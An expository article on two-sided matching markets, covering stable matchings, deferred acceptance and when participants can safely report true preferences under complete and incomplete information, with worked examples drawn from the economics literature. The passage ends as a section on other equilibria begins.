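# When it is safe to act on true preferences in decentralized matching: incentive compatibility and justified envy under incomplete information

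## Two-sided markets, stable matchings and deferred acceptance

In a two-sided matching market, members of two groups pair up, and both groups care about the result. Examples include colleges and students, hospitals and new doctors, and firms and job applicants. Money may change hands, but prices do not determine the matches. Dai and Jordan (2021), in *Learning in Multi-Stage Decentralized Matching Markets*, give the example of an applicant who cannot simply demand the college she prefers, because the college must also choose her.

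Anyone who makes offers in a market like this has to decide how far to follow their own ranking. A college could admit the applicants it values most, or it could pass over some of them because it guesses they will go elsewhere, and admit people who are more likely to come. Economists call a market or procedure incentive compatible when acting on one's true preferences is a best choice. Whether that holds depends on the rules of the market and on how much each participant knows about the others.

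### Preferences, quotas and stability

*College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 2013, a reprint of their 1962 article) starts from a set of students and a set of colleges. Each student ranks the colleges she would be willing to attend, and each college ranks the applicants it would be willing to admit, without ties. Each college also has a quota, the number of students it can enrol. A partner left off a list is unacceptable, meaning that the student would rather attend no college or the college would rather leave a place empty.

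A college with several seats also has to compare whole classes of students. In *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (2007), the economist Alvin Roth gives the usual assumption that replacing one student with another whom the college ranks higher always improves the class, whoever else is in it. Economists call such preferences responsive.

A matching assigns students to colleges so that each student has at most one college and no college exceeds its quota. A blocking pair is a student and a college that are not matched to each other but would both prefer to be. This means that the student prefers the college to what she has, and the college either has a free seat it would give her or prefers her to a student it has taken. A matching is stable if everyone finds their partners acceptable and there is no blocking pair. The definition rules out blocking pairs because the student could ask the college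 for a transfer, the college could release someone it likes less if it is full, and both would gain.

A market with two workers and two firms, each with one job, can show most of what matters. Roth uses such a market in a proof, and Gale and Shapley give the same pattern with two colleges and two applicants.

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Firm f1 | w1 | w2 |
| Firm f2 | w2 | w1 |
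| Worker w1 | f2 | f1 |
| Worker w2 | f1 | f2 |

Each firm's favourite worker prefers the other firm. Of the seven possible matchings, five leave at least one firm and one worker unmatched. Such a pair would rather have each other than nothing, so they block the matching. The other two matchings are stable. If f1 hires w1 and f2 hires w2, each firm has its first choice, so no firm has a reason to join a blocking pair. If f1 hires w2 and f2 hires w1, the same is true of the workers. Both firms prefer the first of these matchings, and both workers prefer the second.

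### Deferred acceptance

Gale and Shapley proved that every market of this kind has at least one stable matching by giving a procedure that finds one. When firms propose, the procedure works as follows.

1. Each firm makes an offer to its favourite worker. A firm with several jobs makes as many offers as it has jobs.
2. Each worker holds the best acceptable offer received so far, without yet committing to it, and refuses the others.
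3. Each firm that has met a refusal makes a new offer to the next acceptable worker on its list.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no firm has a further offer to make. The workers then accept the offers they hold.

In the two-by-two market this takes a single round. Firm f1 makes an offer to w1 and f2 makes one to w2. Each worker has one offer and holds it, so the procedure stops with each firm matched to its first choice and each worker in their second-choice job. If the workers propose instead, w1 applies to f2 and w2 applies to f1, and the procedure stops at the matching the workers prefer.

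Suppose instead that f2 also ranks w1 first. Both firms approach w1, who holds the offer from f2 and refuses f1. In the second round f1 turns to w2, who has no other offer, and the procedure ends with f2 hiring w1 and f1 hiring w2. If f1 had reached w1 a day before f2 and demanded an answer on the spot, w1 would have had to choose between a certain job at f1 and a possible one at f2. Workers hold offers until the end so that they don't face this choice. With n participants on each side, the procedure takes at most n² − 2n + 2 rounds, which is two rounds when n is two.

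To see why the outcome is stable, suppose some firm would rather have a worker it did not get. The firm made offers in order of preference, so it must have made this worker an offer, and the worker must have rejected it for a better one. Workers give up an offer only for one they prefer, so this worker still prefers their final job to the firm's offer, and the pair does not block.

Firm-proposing deferred acceptance gives every firm the best partner it has in any stable matching, and the worker-proposing version does the same for workers. To see why, call a worker achievable for a firm if some stable matching pairs the two. Suppose some firm is refused by an achievable worker, and take the first time this happens, when worker w refuses firm f because she prefers an offer from firm g. No achievable worker has yet refused g, so g prefers w to any other worker it could have in a stable matching.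 In any stable matching that pairs f with w, g would therefore have a worker it likes less than w, or nobody. But then g and w would both gain by pairing up, so the matching would not be stable, which contradicts the assumption that w is achievable for f. The side that receives offers has no such guarantee, which gives its members a motive to misreport their rankings.

### Clearinghouses and decentralized markets

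In a centralized market, a clearinghouse collects a ranking from every participant and uses the rankings to compute the matching. The best-known American example is the National Resident Matching Program, which assigns new doctors to their first hospital jobs, called residencies. Roth reports in *Market design and maintenance* that in 2023 about 5,500 residency programs offered some 40,000 positions to about 48,000 registered applicants. After applications and interviews, both sides submit their rankings and have no further decisions to make. The clearinghouse dates from the early 1950s, and Roth found in 1984 that its original algorithm was equivalent to deferred acceptance with hospitals proposing. The present algorithm, in use since 1998, is a modified version with applicants proposing. It also handles couples who want two jobs near each other, although a stable matching may not exist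 when such couples take part.

Some evidence that stability matters in practice comes from Britain, where regions of the National Health Service set up clearinghouses for new doctors from the 1960s on, each with its own algorithm. Roth (2008), in *What have we learned from market design?*, reports that the unstable algorithms largely failed while the stable ones survived. Because the regions also differed in other ways, he and John Kagel compared the stable Edinburgh algorithm with the unstable Newcastle one in a laboratory, holding other conditions constant. The difference in algorithm alone was enough to reproduce Edinburgh's success and Newcastle's failure.

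In a decentralized market, nobody collects rankings. People make, accept and refuse offers independently. US college admissions work this way. Students apply, colleges send out offers, and a student with several offers accepts one or none, often within a short time. A college with places left may then admit students from its waiting list. *Learning Strategies in Decentralized Matching Markets under Uncertain Preferences* (Dai and Jordan, 2020) uses this market as its running example and describes what can happen when a college misjudges how many students will accept. In 1995–96, Princeton's incoming class had 1,100 students, far more than it had room for, and the university had to set up mobile homes and build new dormitories. In Korea, where students apply to departments with fairly rigid quotas, the government punishes a department that exceeds its quota by sharply cutting its places the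 next year.

In a clearinghouse, acting on true preferences therefore means submitting one's true ranking. Colleges in a decentralized market don't submit rankings, so for them it means making offers to the candidates they value most, which is called straightforward behaviour.

The two kinds of market are less distinct than this suggests, since people can follow something like deferred acceptance without a computer. Clinical psychologists in the United States used to fill positions by telephone on a single "selection day". According to Roth, employers began making offers at nine in the morning, and a candidate could hold only one offer at a time and had to reject the weaker of any two immediately. The rules were close to those of Gale and Shapley, except that the market closed at four in the afternoon, whether or not employers had finished making offers. A great deal of strategic behaviour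 developed around the deadline, and the profession moved to a clearinghouse in 1999.

### What a participant may not know

Under complete information, everyone knows everyone else's preferences. The classical definition of stability belongs to this setting because checking for a blocking pair requires both sides' rankings. Admissions officers know much less. Gale and Shapley open their article by listing what a college may not know about an applicant: whether he has applied elsewhere, how he ranks the colleges he applied to, and which of them will admit him. A college with q seats therefore cannot expect to fill its class by admitting only its q best applicants.

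Such a list mixes ignorance of other people's preferences with ignorance of their strategies, meaning what they will do. In the two-by-two market, a firm can know everyone's preferences and still not know what the other firm will do. Suppose each firm can make one offer, in a single round, and everybody knows all four rankings. If f2 approaches w2, f1 does best to approach w1, its favourite. If f2 approaches w1, w1 will turn f1 down, so f1 does better to approach w2. The same reasoning applies to f2, so either stable matching can result when each firm responds sensibly to the other.

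Let f1 value w1 at 1, w2 at v between 0 and 1, and an empty job at 0, and let p be the probability that f2 makes w1 an offer. An offer to w1 is worth 1 − p to f1. An offer to w2 is worth v, because w2 likes f1 best and always accepts. So f1 can follow its own ranking without loss only if p is at most 1 − v.

If f1 is also unsure of w1's preferences, and believes that w1 prefers f1 to f2 with probability r, then w1 accepts an offer from f1 with probability 1 − p + rp. Dai and Jordan derive an acceptance probability of this form for two colleges. In their model, r depends on how popular the college is that year, which the college does not know when it makes its offers. It can estimate how acceptance varies with popularity from students' responses to its offers in past years, without working out separately what students want and what rival colleges are doing.

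A participant may also be unsure of a partner's quality. *Information-Credible Stability in Matching with Incomplete Information* (2025) studies a simple case in which every firm and worker has high or low productivity and knows its own type but not its partner's. In *Incomplete Information and Matching of Likes* (2025), the firms' types are public, and a firm observes the type of the worker it employs but not the types of workers elsewhere. Such a firm may fail to poach a better worker because it cannot tell that the worker is better, so whether a matching counts as stable depends on how finely firms can tell workers apart. By contrast, each college in Dai and Jordan's model knows what every applicant would be worth to it, from a score that all colleges see and a fit that only it sees, but is unsure who will come.

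### Roth's three requirements

Roth argues that safety is one of three conditions a marketplace must meet to work well. The marketplace must be thick, meaning that a large enough share of the potential participants come together ready to deal with one another. It must overcome congestion by giving people enough time, or making transactions fast enough, to consider the alternatives. And it must be safe for people to participate as simply as possible.

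Before the clearinghouse, the residency market suffered first from a lack of thickness and then from congestion. Hospitals competed by hiring earlier and earlier, and by 1945 some students were accepting jobs almost two years before graduation, often with only one offer and no way to know what others might come. Medical schools then agreed to withhold information about students until a fixed date, which delayed hiring but squeezed it into a short period. When a student took days to reject a hospital's first offer, the hospital found that its next candidates had already taken other jobs, so hospitals began to demand immediate answers.

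New York City's high school admissions suffered from congestion on a larger scale. More than 90,000 students a year applied to over 500 programs. Each student could list up to five choices, and offers went out by letter in three rounds. About 30,000 students ended up at a school they had not listed. After the city adopted a stable clearinghouse in 2003, the number of students it had to place administratively fell to about 3,000 a year.

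In one of Roth's two senses of "safe", a participant loses nothing by dealing inside the marketplace instead of outside it. Hospitals hiring gastroenterologists wanted to return to a clearinghouse in 2006 but feared that rivals would hire candidates before it ran. The professional societies removed much of this risk by letting applicants back out of early acceptances, and 121 of the 154 eligible programs took part.

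In the other sense, which concerns incentive compatibility, it is safe for participants to act on their true preferences if they could not do better by strategizing. Boston's old school assignment system was centralized but unsafe in this sense. It filled each school first with the children who had ranked it first, so a family that ranked a popular school first and didn't get in could find its second choice already full.

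The American market for new economics PhDs has no clearinghouse and shows the same difficulty. The market was thick, since in the years Roth describes most departments held their first interviews at one annual meeting in January. But a recruiting committee could interview perhaps thirty of several hundred applicants. A few top departments could interview whomever they liked best. A lower-ranked department that gave all its slots to candidates the elite departments were also interviewing was likely to hire no one, so most departments had to consider how likely a candidate was to accept an offer as well as how much they liked her.

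## Truthful reports to a clearinghouse

A participant in a clearinghouse can submit a false ranking by changing the order or leaving off partners it would accept, and the clearinghouse cannot detect this. Whether a false ranking can benefit the participant depends on the algorithm, which side makes the offers, and how many seats a college has.

### Dominant strategies

The strictest form of incentive compatibility requires truthful reporting to be a dominant strategy, meaning that a participant's true ranking gets it at least as good a partner as any false ranking would, whatever rankings the others submit. Formally, let φ(P, Q) be the partner a participant receives when it submits the ranking P and everyone else submits the rankings Q. Truthful reporting is dominant if, for every true ranking P, every false ranking P′ and every Q, φ(P, Q) is at least as good as φ(P′, Q) according to P.

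Because the condition covers every Q, the true ranking is a best choice whether the others are honest, dishonest or confused about the rules, so the participant needs no belief about them. Weaker versions of incentive compatibility all require some such belief. In a Nash equilibrium, for example, each participant's strategy only has to be best against the strategies the others actually use. In a Bayesian equilibrium, it only has to be best on average, given what the participant believes about the others' preferences.

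If any ranking could be somebody's true one, then the strict version, in which truth-telling is a dominant strategy for everyone, holds exactly when honesty by all is a Nash equilibrium in every possible market. This is because any false ranking a rival submits would be that rival's true ranking in some other market, and the algorithm treats the two alike.

### The side that makes the offers

Dubins and Freedman (1981), in *Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, and Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, independently proved that under deferred acceptance, reporting true preferences is a dominant strategy for everyone on the proposing side, as long as each participant can be matched with only one partner.

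Part of the reason is that workers hold offers without committing to them, so a firm that is refused by its favourite has lost no chance with its next choice. But an offer can also displace another firm's offer, and that firm then approaches someone else, and so on. It is less obvious that a firm could never gain by withholding an offer that sets off such a chain.

Dubins and Freedman's proof deals with this. In their version students apply to universities, but the argument is the same for firms making offers to workers. Suppose there are equal numbers of firms and workers, all acceptable to one another, and firm f is thinking of lying. The order in which firms make their offers doesn't affect the result, so all the other firms can finish before f begins. One worker, z, then has no offer. Once f begins, the procedure ends as soon as any firm makes an offer to z.

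The main step is a lemma about lists of workers for f to approach. Suppose one list contains everyone on another, and f approaches everyone on the longer one. Then, whatever the order of names on either list, every offer and refusal that the shorter list would have caused eventually happens with the longer list too.

Suppose f reports its preferences truthfully, its top three workers reject it, and it ends up with its fourth choice. Suppose also that some false report would get it worker u, one of those three.

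1. Consider first a lie in which f approaches only workers it likes at least as much as u. All of them are among the three who refuse the honest f. By the lemma, everything that happens under the lie also happens while the honest f works through those three, including the offer to z that ends the procedure. But the procedure can't have ended by then, because the honest f still has to approach its fourth choice. So no such lie gets f any of the three.
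2. Now consider a lie in which f also approaches workers it likes less than u. Strike them off the list. By the first step, f then meets a refusal from everyone who remains, including u. By the lemma, u refuses f under the original lie too, so that lie fails as well.

The same method shows that no group of proposers can lie so that every one of them gets a better partner. But a group can lie so that some members gain and none lose. Dubins and Freedman had hoped to prove this impossible, until David Gale showed them an example with three students and three universities. Two students collude, and one gets a better university while the other gets the same one as before. Roth gives a similar example, in which one man's lie leaves him no worse off and improves the matches of two other men. These examples matter much more when a college has more than one seat than when every participant is separate.

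### Why truth cannot be dominant for both sides

Workers have no such protection when firms propose. In the two-by-two market, w1 gets f1, her second choice, when everyone reports honestly. Suppose w1 instead lists only f2, declaring f1 unacceptable.

1. Firm f1 makes an offer to w1, and f2 makes one to w2. Worker w1 refuses f1, and w2 holds the offer from f2.
2. Firm f1 turns to w2. She prefers f1, so she holds its offer and refuses f2.
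3. Firm f2 turns to w1, who accepts.

Worker w1 now has f2, her first choice. Because she refused f1, w2 could leave f2 for f1, and f2 then made w1 an offer. Her lie is called a truncation because she kept her true order but cut off the bottom of the list. Truncation is risky. If w2 had preferred f2, she would have refused f1 in the second step, and w1 would have ended with no job. So w1 can be sure of gaining only if she knows something about the others' preferences.

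Letting the workers propose does not solve the problem, because f1 can then gain by misreporting. With honest reports f1 gets w2, its second choice. If it lists only w1, the only stable matching for the submitted rankings gives it w1.

The argument extends to every stable mechanism, meaning any algorithm that always produces a stable matching for the submitted rankings. The true rankings in this market have two stable matchings, so the algorithm must choose one of them. If it chooses the one the firms prefer, w1 can truncate her list so that the workers' preferred matching is the only stable one left, and the algorithm must select it. If it chooses the one the workers prefer, f1 can force the firms' preferred matching in the same way. Somebody gains by lying in either case, so no stable mechanism makes truth-telling a dominant strategy for everyone. Roth first proved this with three men and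 three women who had to rank everybody on the other side, so the participants who lie in his proof reorder their lists instead of shortening them.

The difficulty comes from requiring stability. Roth describes another procedure, like a sports draft, in which firms take turns picking a worker. Firms can safely pick their favourite among those left, and workers can't gain by lying because the procedure doesn't use their rankings. But suppose both firms rank w1 first, f1 picks first, and w1 prefers f2. The draft matches w1 with f1, so w1 and f2 form a blocking pair.

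Roth concluded that if students propose in college admissions, only colleges have a reason to lie, and that a college's ranking is often easier to check than a student's. Exam scores and grades leave a college less room to invent a ranking, and anti-discrimination law already relies on courts being able to examine how a college chose its students.

### Colleges with several seats

Roth (1985) showed that a college with several seats can gain by lying about its preferences even when colleges make the offers. In 1982 Roth had believed that his results carried over unchanged to such colleges, and Dubins and Freedman had stated outright that universities making offers could not gain by lying. They mistakenly reasoned that a college with q seats can be replaced by q copies of itself with one seat each.

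We can see why in the two-by-two market by giving f1 a second job to fill and changing nothing else. When firms propose and everyone reports truthfully, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Firm f1 makes offers to both workers, and f2 makes one to w2. She prefers f1 and refuses f2.
2. Firm f2 turns to w1, who prefers it to f1 and drops the offer from f1.
3. Firm f1 has nobody left to approach. It ends up with w2 and an empty job.

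If f1 lists only w1, it approaches w1 and f2 approaches w2. Neither worker has another offer, so f1 gets w1, whom it prefers to w2. It would get the same result by claiming to have only one job. Its honest offer to w2 hurt f1 because it took w2 away from f2, which then approached w1.

Making the workers propose would not remove f1's incentive to lie. The honest rankings and the rankings with f1's lie each have only one stable matching, so f1 has the same incentive under every stable mechanism.

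The empty job is not essential. Roth's own example has four students and four seats, two at college c1 and one each at c2 and c3.

| | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| c1 (two seats) | s1, s2, s3, s4 |
| c2 | s1, s2, s3, s4 |
| c3 | s3, s1, s2, s4 |
| s1 | c3, c1, c2 |
| s2 | c2, c1, c3 |
| s3 | c1, c3, c2 |
| s4 | c1, c2, c3 |

If everyone is honest, c1 enrols s3 and s4, its third and fourth choices. If c1 instead lists only s2 and s4, it enrols both. This replaces s3 with s2, so c1 is better off as long as swapping in a better student always improves the class. Because c1 doesn't list s1 or s3, c2 and c3 can enrol their first choices, and neither tries to enrol s2. All three colleges do better than in the best stable matching that honest reports could give them, but s1, s2 and s3 end up at colleges they like less.

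The copying argument fails because a college cares about all its seats together. If each seat were a separate participant, none could improve its own match by misreporting its preferences. But one participant's misreport can improve another's match without worsening its own, as in Gale's example of the two colluding students. A college that holds both seats can therefore gain by misreporting.

With Roth's correction, the position under deferred acceptance is as follows.

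| | Students | Colleges with one seat | Colleges with several seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students propose | Truth is dominant | Not dominant | Not dominant |
| Colleges propose | Not dominant | Truth is dominant | Not dominant |

This limits what can be claimed for colleges in a decentralized market, because Roth's framework also covers decentralized procedures, where colleges reveal their rankings through their offers. If such a market always reached a stable matching, following its true ranking could not be a dominant strategy for every college with several seats. The theorem does not apply to a market that fails to reach stable matchings, but honesty can still be unsafe there. When each firm could make only one offer, f1's best choice depended on what f2 did. A claim like Dai and Jordan's, that colleges can safely make offers down their true ranking, therefore has to rest on something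 weaker than dominance, such as a belief about how rivals will behave.

A college with one seat can do as well by truncating its list as by any other lie, but a college with several seats may need to leave out students from the top or middle of its list, as c1 did. Kojima and Pathak (2009), in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets*, call this a dropping strategy and prove that some dropping strategy does at least as well as any other false report, including a false number of seats. A college can also arrange a match with a student before the clearinghouse runs. In New York, under the unstable system that the city later replaced, a school with 100 places might declare 40 and fill the other 60 itself.

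### Large markets

A participant on the receiving side gains from a false ranking only if the chain of refusals it starts eventually brings that participant a better offer. This may be rare in a market with thousands of participants. Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson, who redesigned the residency match, treated the rankings submitted in 1996 as true and found that 21 of 24,749 applicants could have changed their own result with a false ranking. Fewer than one in a hundred hospital programs could have gained by truncating their lists or hiding positions. Roth and Peranson conjectured that these shares go to zero as such markets grow, provided that applicants' lists stay short.

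Immorlica and Mahdian (2005), in *Marriage, Honesty, and Stability*, proved a version of this for one-to-one matching markets. In college terms, each student lists k colleges drawn at random, with popular colleges more likely to be drawn, and colleges may rank students in any way. If k stays fixed as the market grows, the expected share of colleges with more than one stable partner goes to zero. In these markets, no lie can get a participant a better match than its best stable partner, so a college with only one stable partner has no reason to lie if the others are honest.

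If all colleges are equally popular and each student lists k of them, the expected number of colleges with more than one stable partner is at most e^(k+1) + k², however large the market. For lists of three, this is about 64, a small share of a market with 10,000 colleges. But residency applicants list about 15 programs, and for k = 15 the bound is nearly nine million, far above the roughly 20,000 positions in the match. The bound is uninformative for lists that long, and the 1996 data are better evidence.

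Even if only a small share of colleges can gain by lying, that share may include the most important ones. Immorlica and Mahdian also concluded that any given participant's chance of gaining by a lie vanishes, and that honesty by everyone is an approximate equilibrium. Kojima and Pathak showed with a counterexample that neither conclusion follows from the share being small. In their example, each draw on a student's list produces c1 with probability 1/3 and c2 with probability 1/3, and the other colleges share the remaining probability. College c1 ranks s2 first and s1 second, and c2 ranks them the other way round. However many other colleges there are, the probability is 1/36 that s1 puts c1 first and c2 second while s2 does the reverse. These four then form a copy of the two-by-two market, and when students propose, c1 can get s2 instead of s1 by listing only s2.

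Kojima and Pathak also extended the theory to colleges with several seats, in a clearinghouse where students propose. They assume that students' lists have a fixed length, that no college's quota exceeds a fixed limit, that the number of students grows at most in proportion to the number of colleges, and that every college finds every student acceptable. Students' lists are independent draws from the same distribution. As the number of colleges grows, the expected share that could gain by any false ranking or quota, if everyone else were honest, goes to zero. This holds even if each college knows everybody's preferences. Because lists are short, many colleges have free seats. A student whom one college rejects, or someone she displaces elsewhere, soon reaches one of these seats, which ends the chain of rejections.

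Very popular colleges are the exception, because chains are likely to pass through them. To cover them, Kojima and Pathak add a condition called sufficient thickness, which requires the expected number of reasonably popular colleges with free seats to grow without limit as the market grows. The condition holds if the most popular college is no more than some fixed number of times as popular as, say, the median one. Under this condition, honesty by every college is an approximate equilibrium, meaning that no college can raise its expected utility by more than a small amount ε by lying. The result assumes that a college knows how students' preferences are distributed but not what each student wants.

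The assumption of independent lists also matters. Immorlica and Mahdian give an example in which colleges come in fixed pairs, and each student picks a pair at random and lists only those two colleges, in random order. Half the colleges rank the students in one order and half in the reverse order. At least 1/(8e) of the colleges, or about 4.6%, have more than one stable partner, however large the market gets. Something similar could happen if most students chose between the same two local colleges.

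Short lists are the more controversial assumption. If N people on each side instead rank everyone on the other side uniformly at random, the number of pairs that appear in some stable matching grows like N ln N (cited in Gimbert, Mathieu and Mauras, 2019), or about ten stable partners each when N is 20,000. Lee (2016), in *Incentive Compatibility of Large Centralized Matching Markets*, objects that short lists are partly a result of the behaviour the theory is meant to explain. Hospitals interview only doctors they think they can get, so the submitted lists already reflect a judgement about who is attainable. Lee also argues that if lists were short and similar, many positions would stay empty, but only 4.3% did in the 2015 residency match.

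Lee therefore assumes that everyone finds everyone acceptable and measures how much a participant can gain by lying. A worker's value to a firm depends on a common part, which is the same for all firms, and a private part specific to that firm. Firms' values to workers have the same form. With one job per firm, most firms in a large market have several stable partners but are nearly indifferent among them. In every stable matching, such a firm hires a worker whose standing in the common part is about the same as its own and whose private part is close to the best possible. Since a participant can gain at most the difference between its best and worst stable partners by lying, most would gain less than ε. In simulations with 26,000 participants on each side and utilities between 0 and 1, the largest expected gain was between 0.0004 and 0.0034, depending on the weight of the common part.

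"Approximately" means something different here. Kojima and Pathak show that few colleges could gain anything by misreporting and that, in thick markets, none can expect to gain much. In Lee's model many participants could gain something, but for most of them the gain is too small to matter. Lee's equilibrium also allows a small share of participants, who have more to gain, to truncate their lists while the rest report truthfully.

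Lee's equilibrium result is narrower for firms with several jobs. It applies when workers propose and firms can lie only by truncating their lists or understating their number of jobs. It excludes dropping strategies like the one c1 used in Roth's example, because one firm's dropping can increase another firm's incentive to lie. The result also requires both sides of the market to grow. If a fixed number of firms face a growing number of workers, each firm keeps enough market power to gain from a false report, so the result gives little reason to expect truthful reports from a few large universities competing for the same applicants.

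## Truthful reports when others' preferences are unknown

When firms propose in the two-by-two market, w1 can lie by listing only f2. She then gets f2 if w2 prefers f1, but no job if w2 prefers f2. Suppose she knows how the firms rank the workers but not which firm w2 prefers. She values f2 at 1, f1 at u (between 0 and 1) and no job at 0, and she assigns probability p to w2 preferring f1.

An honest report gets her f1 whatever w2 prefers, so it is worth u to her. The lie is worth 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is p, and it beats honesty only if p exceeds u. If f1 is worth 0.6 to her, she should lie only if she is more than 60% sure that w2's preferences will make the lie succeed.

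### Weaker kinds of incentive compatibility

Reporting truthfully is not a dominant strategy for w1, because w2 might report a preference for f1. Weaker notions of incentive compatibility differ in which possibilities they include and how much weight they give each one.

Truth-telling is ex-post incentive compatible if it is a best choice in every market a participant considers possible, provided the others are honest. She would then have no reason to change her report even if she learned everyone's true ranking. For w1, this holds only if p is 0. Even then, honesty is not a dominant strategy for w1, because w2 might falsely report that she prefers f1.

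Truth-telling is ordinal Bayesian incentive compatible if it gives a participant the highest expected utility under her beliefs, for every utility function consistent with her ranking. Equivalently, for every k, the honest report must give her at least as good a chance of matching with one of her top k partners as any other report would. Truth-telling fails this test for worker w1 whenever p is above 0, because the honest report gives her no chance of matching with f2 and the lie gives her a chance of p.

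Bayesian incentive compatibility requires only that honesty be best for a worker given her actual utilities. For w1 this means that p is at most u. Suppose w2 faces a similar gamble, so that each worker independently prefers the firm that ranks her second with probability p, and values her own second choice at u. Then honesty by everyone is a Bayesian equilibrium exactly when p is at most u.

Fernandez (2018), in *Essays on Market Design*, proposes a definition of regret that does not use probabilities. A participant regrets her report if, once she sees the matching, there is another report that would have done at least as well in every market consistent with what she knows, and better in at least one. If w1 reports truthfully and gets f1, she does not regret it, because listing only f2 might have left her without a job. If she lists only f2 and gets no job, she regrets it, because a truthful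 report could not have left her worse off and might have got her f1.

| Notion | What honesty must satisfy | Holds for w1 if |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant strategy | Best against all reports | Never |
| Ex-post | Best in every market she considers possible, if others are honest | p = 0 |
| Ordinal Bayesian | Best on average for all utilities that fit her ranking | p = 0 |
| Bayesian | Best on average for her own utilities | p ≤ u |
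| Regret-free | Never clearly inferior in hindsight | p < 1 |

Fernandez proved that in one-to-one markets under deferred acceptance, the truth is the only report that can never lead to regret, for both sides and whichever side proposes. He also showed that somebody can regret being honest under any other rule that picks a stable matching at a fixed position between the firms' favourite and the workers' favourite, such as the median. When colleges have several seats, deferred acceptance keeps the property for both sides if students propose, but not if colleges do. Chen and Möller (2024), in *Regret-free truth-telling in school choice with consent*, use the same idea to defend a school assignment rule under which honesty is not a dominant strategy.

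However, avoiding regret can mean accepting a much lower expected payoff. If u is 0.2 and p is 0.9, w1 expects 0.2 from honesty and 0.9 from the lie, but only honesty guarantees that she won't regret her choice. Fernandez's result therefore explains why people who care a great deal about regret are honest, but it does not show that honesty maximises anyone's expected payoff.

### What uncertainty changes

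Roth (1989), in *Two-sided matching with incomplete information about others' preferences*, was the first to analyze strategic behavior in stable clearinghouses whose participants do not know one another's preferences. According to Ehlers and Massó (2007), in *Incomplete Information and Singleton Cores in Matching Markets*, he found that the main results about dominant and dominated strategies still hold, but those about Nash equilibria do not. Firms that propose can therefore still safely report their true preferences.

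Under complete information, if firms propose and are honest, every equilibrium produces a matching that is stable for the true preferences, even if some workers lie, as happened when w1 truncated her list. This is one of the results that fail when participants don't know each other's preferences.

This is no longer true once w1 is unsure about w2's preferences. If p exceeds u, there is an equilibrium in which w1 lists only f2 and everyone else is honest. But if w2 prefers f2, w1 and f1 both end up unmatched, although they would rather be matched to each other. Roth constructed a market, with uncertainty on both sides, in which no stable mechanism can be relied on to produce a matching that is stable for the true preferences.

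Even workers who know very little about others' preferences can rule out some misreports. In 1999, Alvin Roth and Uriel Rothblum studied workers with so little information that swapping the names of two firms in everyone's rankings would not change the probabilities the workers assign to those rankings. Such a worker always has a best report that is either her true list or a truncation of it. Fernandez, Rudov and Yariv (2021) contrast this result with their own in *Centralized Matching with Incomplete Information*.

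To see why, suppose w1 knows only that she prefers f2 to f1, and thinks that each of the other three participants is equally likely to have either ranking. Counting through the eight cases gives her these chances when firms propose:

| Report by w1 | Gets f2 | Gets f1 | No job |
|---|---|---|---|
| f2, then f1 (true) | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| f1, then f2 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 0 |
| f2 only | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

Because the two firms look alike to her, reversing her list just swaps her chances of getting each one, so she gets the worse firm more often. This symmetry does not extend to having a job and having none, so truncating her list can help her. Truncation gives her an expected utility of 3/4, compared with 5/8 + 3u/8 for reporting truthfully, so she gains from it if u is below 1/3. A worker with no particular information about her rivals may therefore still gain by leaving out a firm she finds barely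 acceptable.

### When every possible market has one stable matching

Ehlers and Massó proved that in one-to-one markets, truthful reporting by everyone is an ordinal Bayesian equilibrium under a stable mechanism exactly when every market the participants consider possible has a single stable matching. In such an equilibrium, honesty is safe whatever the participants' utilities are. The result holds for every stable mechanism.

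Suppose first that the true market has one stable matching, and that a worker could get firm g by lying.

1. She could also get g by listing nobody else. The matching in which she has g stays stable under that shorter list, and the same participants are unmatched in every stable matching, so any stable mechanism would give her g.
2. Worker-proposing deferred acceptance is one such mechanism, and no worker can gain by lying to it.
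3. After an honest report, that mechanism selects the only stable matching, as does every other stable mechanism. So g is no better than the partner she gets by being honest.

The same argument with firms proposing covers the firms.

Suppose one of the possible markets has two or more stable matchings. In that market some agent, say worker w, gets a partner she likes less than firm f, her best stable partner. If she truncates her list just below f, she gets f in that market. She also still gets f or better in every other possible market where a truthful list would have given her f or better. Truncation therefore raises her overall chance of getting f or better, and she benefits if she likes f much more than the next firm on her list.

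If all hospitals rank applicants by the same exam grades, there is only one stable matching, whatever the applicants want. But even a one-in-a-million chance of a second one violates the theorem's condition. At those odds, w1 would gain by lying only if u were below one in a million, meaning that f1 was barely better to her than no job. For a participant with ordinary utilities, the approximate results for large markets are a better guide than this theorem.

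The theorem also fails for colleges with several seats. In Ehlers and Massó's counterexample, one firm in the two-by-two market has a second job and gains by lying, although there is only one stable matching. For many-to-one markets, Ehlers and Massó (2015) proved in *Matching markets under (in)complete information* that a set of strategies is an ordinal Bayesian equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium in every market considered possible. Honesty that is safe in the ordinal Bayesian sense is therefore also safe ex post.

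Ehlers and Massó (2018) showed in *Robust Design in Monotonic Matching Markets* that this equivalence can fail in the student-proposing version if colleges always prefer a fuller class. In their example, a college with two seats ranks four students in the order s1, s2, s3, s4. If it reports truthfully, it enrols s3 and s4 with probability q < 1/2, and s1 and s3 otherwise. Dropping s3 from its list would get it s1 and s4 in the first case but leave it with s1 and an empty seat in the second.

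A college that knew it was in the first case would drop s3, so honesty is not ex-post incentive compatible. A college that doesn't know does better by being honest if it dislikes empty seats. If it is honest, it always fills both seats, and with probability 1 − q it gets s1 and s3, a better class than s1 and s4. But a college that prefers s1 alone to s3 and s4 together might gain from dropping s3, so the two notions coincide when such preferences are allowed. If colleges propose, the two notions coincide even for colleges that always want a full class. Honesty that is safe under one belief is then also safe under any other belief that allows the same markets.

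### Other equilibria

When honesty is an equilibrium, there can be other equilibria too. Fernandez, Rudov and Yariv assume that each possible market has a single stable matching, so honesty is an equilibrium in all their examples. They then look for other equilibria. Their main example has three firms and three workers. Firms know which of two equally likely states holds, but workers do not. The numbers in brackets are the workers' utilities.

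| | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| f1 | w1, w3, w2 |
| f2 in state 1 | w2, w1, w3 |
| f2 in state 2 | w2, w3, w1 |
| f3 | w3, w2, w1 |
| w1 | f2 (5), f1 (2), f3 (1) |
| w2 | f1 (5), f2 (2), f3 (1) |
| w3 | f2 (5), f1 (2), f3 (1) |

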